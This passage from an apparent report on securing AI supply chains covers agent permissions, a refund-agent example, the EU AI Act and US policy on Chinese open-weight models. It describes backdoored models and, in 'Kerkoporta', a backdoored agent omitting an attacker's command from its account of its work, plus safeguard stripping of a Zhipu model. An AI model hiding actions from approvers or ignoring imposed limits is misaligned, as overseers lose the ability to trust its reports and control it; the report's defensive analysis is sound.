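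People who check generated code should work from the requirements, and ideally write some of the tests before the model writes any code. Those tests should cover what unauthorized users must not be able to do. A test that requests the admin page without logging in would have caught the worst flaw in the application R1 wrote for Uyghurs. Few teams can check all their code this way, so they might reserve it for logins, payments, encryption and code that handles text from outsiders.

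A company can let its developers install packages only from its own collection of approved copies. Somebody has to review each addition, which slows people down. But Churilov found that few of the package names models invent are ever uploaded, so blocking an invented name nearly always stops an installation that would have failed anyway. Some teams also refuse package versions less than a week or two old, to give others time to find malware in them. These teams need an exception for urgent security fixes.

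Recording which model wrote which code also helps. If a model later proves to be compromised, the company can review just the files that model worked on. Without that record, the company may have to review all the code it produced while the model was in use.

### Agents: access, outgoing data, approval and logs

An agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. The systems it acts on should enforce those limits, since a backdoored model can ignore an instruction in its prompt not to access the payroll. Outgoing data should be limited too. The agent's software can block every address that isn't on a short list, although an attacker could still send data through a permitted email account.

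Approval requests can be rare if they cover only actions that nobody can undo. At the rate Anthropic found among its customers' agents, a person would have to approve about eight in every 1,000 calls. Ordinary software, not the model, should decide which calls need approval. The approver also has to see the actual recipient and amount, because the model's account may leave something out. In *Kerkoporta*, a backdoored agent omitted the attacker's command from its account of the work.

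Logs can shorten an attack and help explain it, but they don't prevent the first theft. They should include what the agent read, each tool call and the hash of the model files, and the agent should be unable to edit the logs.

Safeguards that try to change how the model responds can disrupt legitimate work far more than limits set outside the model. One defence that Fogel and colleagues tested left the agent unable to do any of its legitimate work. A $100 limit in the payment system does not stop the agent from doing tasks that cost less than $100.

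### From summaries to refunds

A retailer might use an open-weight model to summarise complaints. Its security team approves the model after comparing 500 summaries with the original messages. A clerk reads each summary, opens the complaint if anything seems odd, and decides whether to pay a refund. To save time, the retailer then gives the model a tool for issuing refunds. Little of the original approval still applies, even though the weights are the same, because the team based it on the model's summaries.

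| What to review | Model that summarises | Agent that issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output | A clerk | Payment software |
| Who can supply a trigger | Any customer | Any customer, who can now profit directly |
| Evidence needed | Accurate summaries | Correct decisions on past requests, and resistance to hostile messages |
| Files and settings | Weights, and the template for plain text | The same weights, plus the template's handling of tools and the new harness |
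| Access | Text of the complaint | Orders, customer records and payments |
| Recovery | The clerk reads the complaint | The retailer must recover the money and switch to manual decisions |

The retailer should check the template again because templates often contain separate instructions for tool calls, which the summariser never used. The retailer should also confirm that the agent runs the same compressed copy that the security team tested.

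Ordinary software can provide most of the protection. Before issuing a refund, it can check that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money is going back to the original card. A backdoored model could still refund customers who don't deserve it, but it couldn't send $50,000 to a stranger.

Suppose the retailer normally pays 1,200 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, for a total of $48,000. It could send requests above $100 to a clerk and stop the agent when the day's total reaches $55,000. An attacker who kept every claim under $100 could still steal about $7,000 on an ordinary day. On a busy day after Christmas, the daily limit would also make honest customers wait for a clerk.

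The retailer might let the agent only propose refunds for the first month, while clerks make the decisions. If the agent handled 60,000 requests without a bad proposal, its ordinary error rate would probably be below one in 20,000, by the sampling formula. But the trial would not reveal a trigger that no customer had used, so the spending limits should stay in place afterwards. If the approval names the model's exact version, its task and its tools, it will be clear that a new tool requires another review.

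### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases many of its duties on what an AI system is used for. It has banned a few uses since February 2025. Its high-risk list includes systems that rank job applicants or score people's creditworthiness, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, including models that a recruiter's supplier downloads.

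Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Duties also depend on whether a company provides or uses the system. A business that only uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The business takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer started using its complaint summariser to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it left the model's weights unchanged.

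The refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk list. As its provider, the retailer would mainly have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that took effect in August 2026. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, so a system can be low-risk under it and still cost its owner a lot of money.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. They must document the model for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though such a summary would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. Open-source developers don't have to supply the documentation unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner generally counts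 as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most people who fine-tune, compress and re-upload models on Hugging Face therefore have few duties under this part of the Act, even though any of them could tamper with a model.

### Guidance from NIST and cybersecurity agencies

NIST's voluntary risk management framework recommends that organisations include pre-trained models in their regular monitoring and plan for the failure of high-risk systems that come from other companies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries issued in 2024, is more specific. It recommends inspecting an imported model in a secure development area before running it on a company's main network. This precaution would have limited the damage the fake Qwen2 models could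 do, whatever task they were advertised for.

In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners published minimum contents for AI bills of materials. The guidance, which TechInformed describes as voluntary, covers seven groups of information, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. It is meant for companies that use AI as well as those that build it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) suggests that these lists could also help companies meet some of the EU Act's documentation duties. None of the seven groups, as Morgan Lewis lists them, is specifically for what the system may do without approval, so a company would have to record the agent's spending limit separately.

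### US limits by country of origin

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors.

The broadest limit on a single developer applies to DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products built on its models. The order's release date is 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on the release date, it ended about four weeks before the order was published. The order does not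 cover national security systems, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

Much of the department's reasoning concerns DeepSeek's own service and apps, including the servers in China, the collection of personal details and flaws in the iPhone app. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own server would avoid these problems. DHS also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This risk applies to a local copy too, but it applies equally to any model from an unfamiliar source. Until they finish removing the products, agencies are encouraged to monitor network traffic, add logging and control outgoing data. These safeguards are sensible for an agent from any country.

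The Pentagon instead restricts contracts with particular companies. Its list of Chinese military companies grew to 188 in June 2026 and includes Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, and Baidu. A ban on direct contracts with listed companies began on 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue. Someone who downloads Qwen for free signs no contract with Alibaba, so banning direct contracts is a poor way to control the use of Qwen's weights.

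Other proposals would go further. The General Services Administration, which runs many federal purchasing contracts, drafted a clause with new requirements on the sources of AI systems and on how suppliers handle changes. LexBlog points out that the clause would make contractors responsible for the commercial AI services they rely on. It was still a draft in July, when *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported that contractors wanted more revisions. MeriTalk explains that the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar agencies from using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries, with limited exceptions.

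### The House report and DoorDash

The two House committees that investigated Airbnb made 12 recommendations in their November 2026 report. They want a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, so that buyers can identify the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models and an American programme to build open-weight ones.

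According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site. But companies' use of these models is hard to track because a free download leaves no invoice. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

DoorDash knew quite a lot about its use of Chinese models. It told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each had at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. According to IANS, DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

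The number of models is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to replace. A list based on cost could also leave out a model with a lot of authority, since a small fraud filter might cost less than $5,000 to run and still decide thousands of payments. If the deeply embedded model turned out to be compromised, DoorDash would have to choose between switching off the feature and running a suspect model for months. An agency with a similar DeepSeek product would probably lose the feature if it obeyed an order to remove the product "immediately". Companies can replace a model faster if they keep their test cases and a second model ready, though maintaining a spare costs money.

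The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Removing a model doesn't involve replacing hardware, but they argue that models may be harder to find because anyone can rename and adapt a copy. They also warn about dependence on future versions, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can normally keep running its current copy under the old licence, but it may fall behind if it can't get the next version.

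### A "supply chain risk" without tampering

In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, an American company, a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Pentagon did not base the label on a claim that anyone had altered Claude's weights or hidden a backdoor in them.

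Two laws let the government exclude a supplier on these grounds, according to Mondaq. One is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which DHS later used against DeepSeek. The Act requires a risk assessment, notice to the company and consideration of less intrusive measures. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that orders under the Act should cover only contractors' federal work, although the administration had announced that contractors could have no commercial activity with Anthropic. When JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* appeared, nobody had publicly issued an order against Anthropic under the Act.

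Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, while it considered the case. Because the cases involve different legal powers, a contractor has to check both to learn the label's current status. Whatever the outcome, an engineer shouldn't read "supply chain risk" as a technical finding. The Pentagon had a real concern that a supplier might refuse a use the Pentagon considered essential, but scanning the model would neither confirm nor remove that risk.

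### Origin, evidence and use

One argument for judging models by their origin is that testing may not find a backdoor. A government that can compel a developer might order it to plant one, and a skilled developer could hide it well. In announcing the investigation, the House Select Committee on China wrote that companies that adopt Chinese models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

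Suppose a buyer puts the chance of such a backdoor at one in 1,000, and a scanner catches only 10% of backdoors this good and wrongly flags 1% of sound models. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.91 in 1,000, so the buyer's view of the developer matters much more than the test. This is a strong argument, and it will hold unless scanners improve a great deal.

But the argument doesn't justify the same decision for every use. If a backdoor in a recipe writer would cost $20,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of one is an expected loss of $20, and a cheaper model could easily save more than that. The same chance of a backdoor that would cost $500 million in software controlling a power grid is an expected loss of $500,000, so paying for a different model makes sense. A foreign government is also more likely to target a grid than a recipe site. The committees' proposal to keep Chinese models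 out of high-risk infrastructure functions fits this reasoning better than a bar on all federal systems, which would apply equally to a spelling checker and a payment system unless someone obtained a waiver.

Origin can also be hard to define. In 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from R1, so their starting weights were American but much of their later training was Chinese. US agencies accuse Chinese developers of training on the output of American models. That accusation may justify action against the developers, but training on stolen answers doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe for the company that runs it. IANS also reports that the committees found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, which suggests that the military values the model but isn't evidence of tampering.

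The committees also cite evidence about attackers, including an estimate that it would cost about $4,400 to strip most of the safeguards from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. The stripped model refused only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from roughly 95%. That is a good reason for a power company to strengthen its defences, but removing Chinese models from its own systems would not stop a hacker from using one.

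People who favour open models start with cost. The committees concede that American developers offer no open-weight model with the same mix of price and performance as Chinese models. In a ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, warn that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. These experts have an interest in that conclusion, but the ranking supports part of it.

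Local control also matters because a supplier can't withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded, or see the data the company feeds them. When closed models would not help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, the company could still use a Chinese open one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows that a customer can lose access to a sound American model for political reasons.

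Open weights allow the use of tools such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner and let independent researchers check a developer's claims. But few companies inspect what they download, and those that do can't rule out a backdoor. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended gathering more evidence and keeping the option of restrictions for later models, so its conclusion doesn't settle whether to restrict models two years newer.

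Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will ignore security to get a lower initial cost. If so, asking each company to weigh the evidence about a model and how it will be used will fail, and a simple ban has the advantage that people can follow it without expert help. DoorDash's list of 25 model families suggests that at least one large company keeps track of the models it uses, though it compiled the list for a congressional inquiry.

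The evidence so far shows no clear pattern by country. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score in Booz Allen's comparison, and GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack that CAISI tried, while earlier DeepSeek models did badly. Judging models by evidence also depends on someone publishing it, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate content. A school or news agency can run such tests itself on the subjects it covers, but a small one may not have the staff or money.
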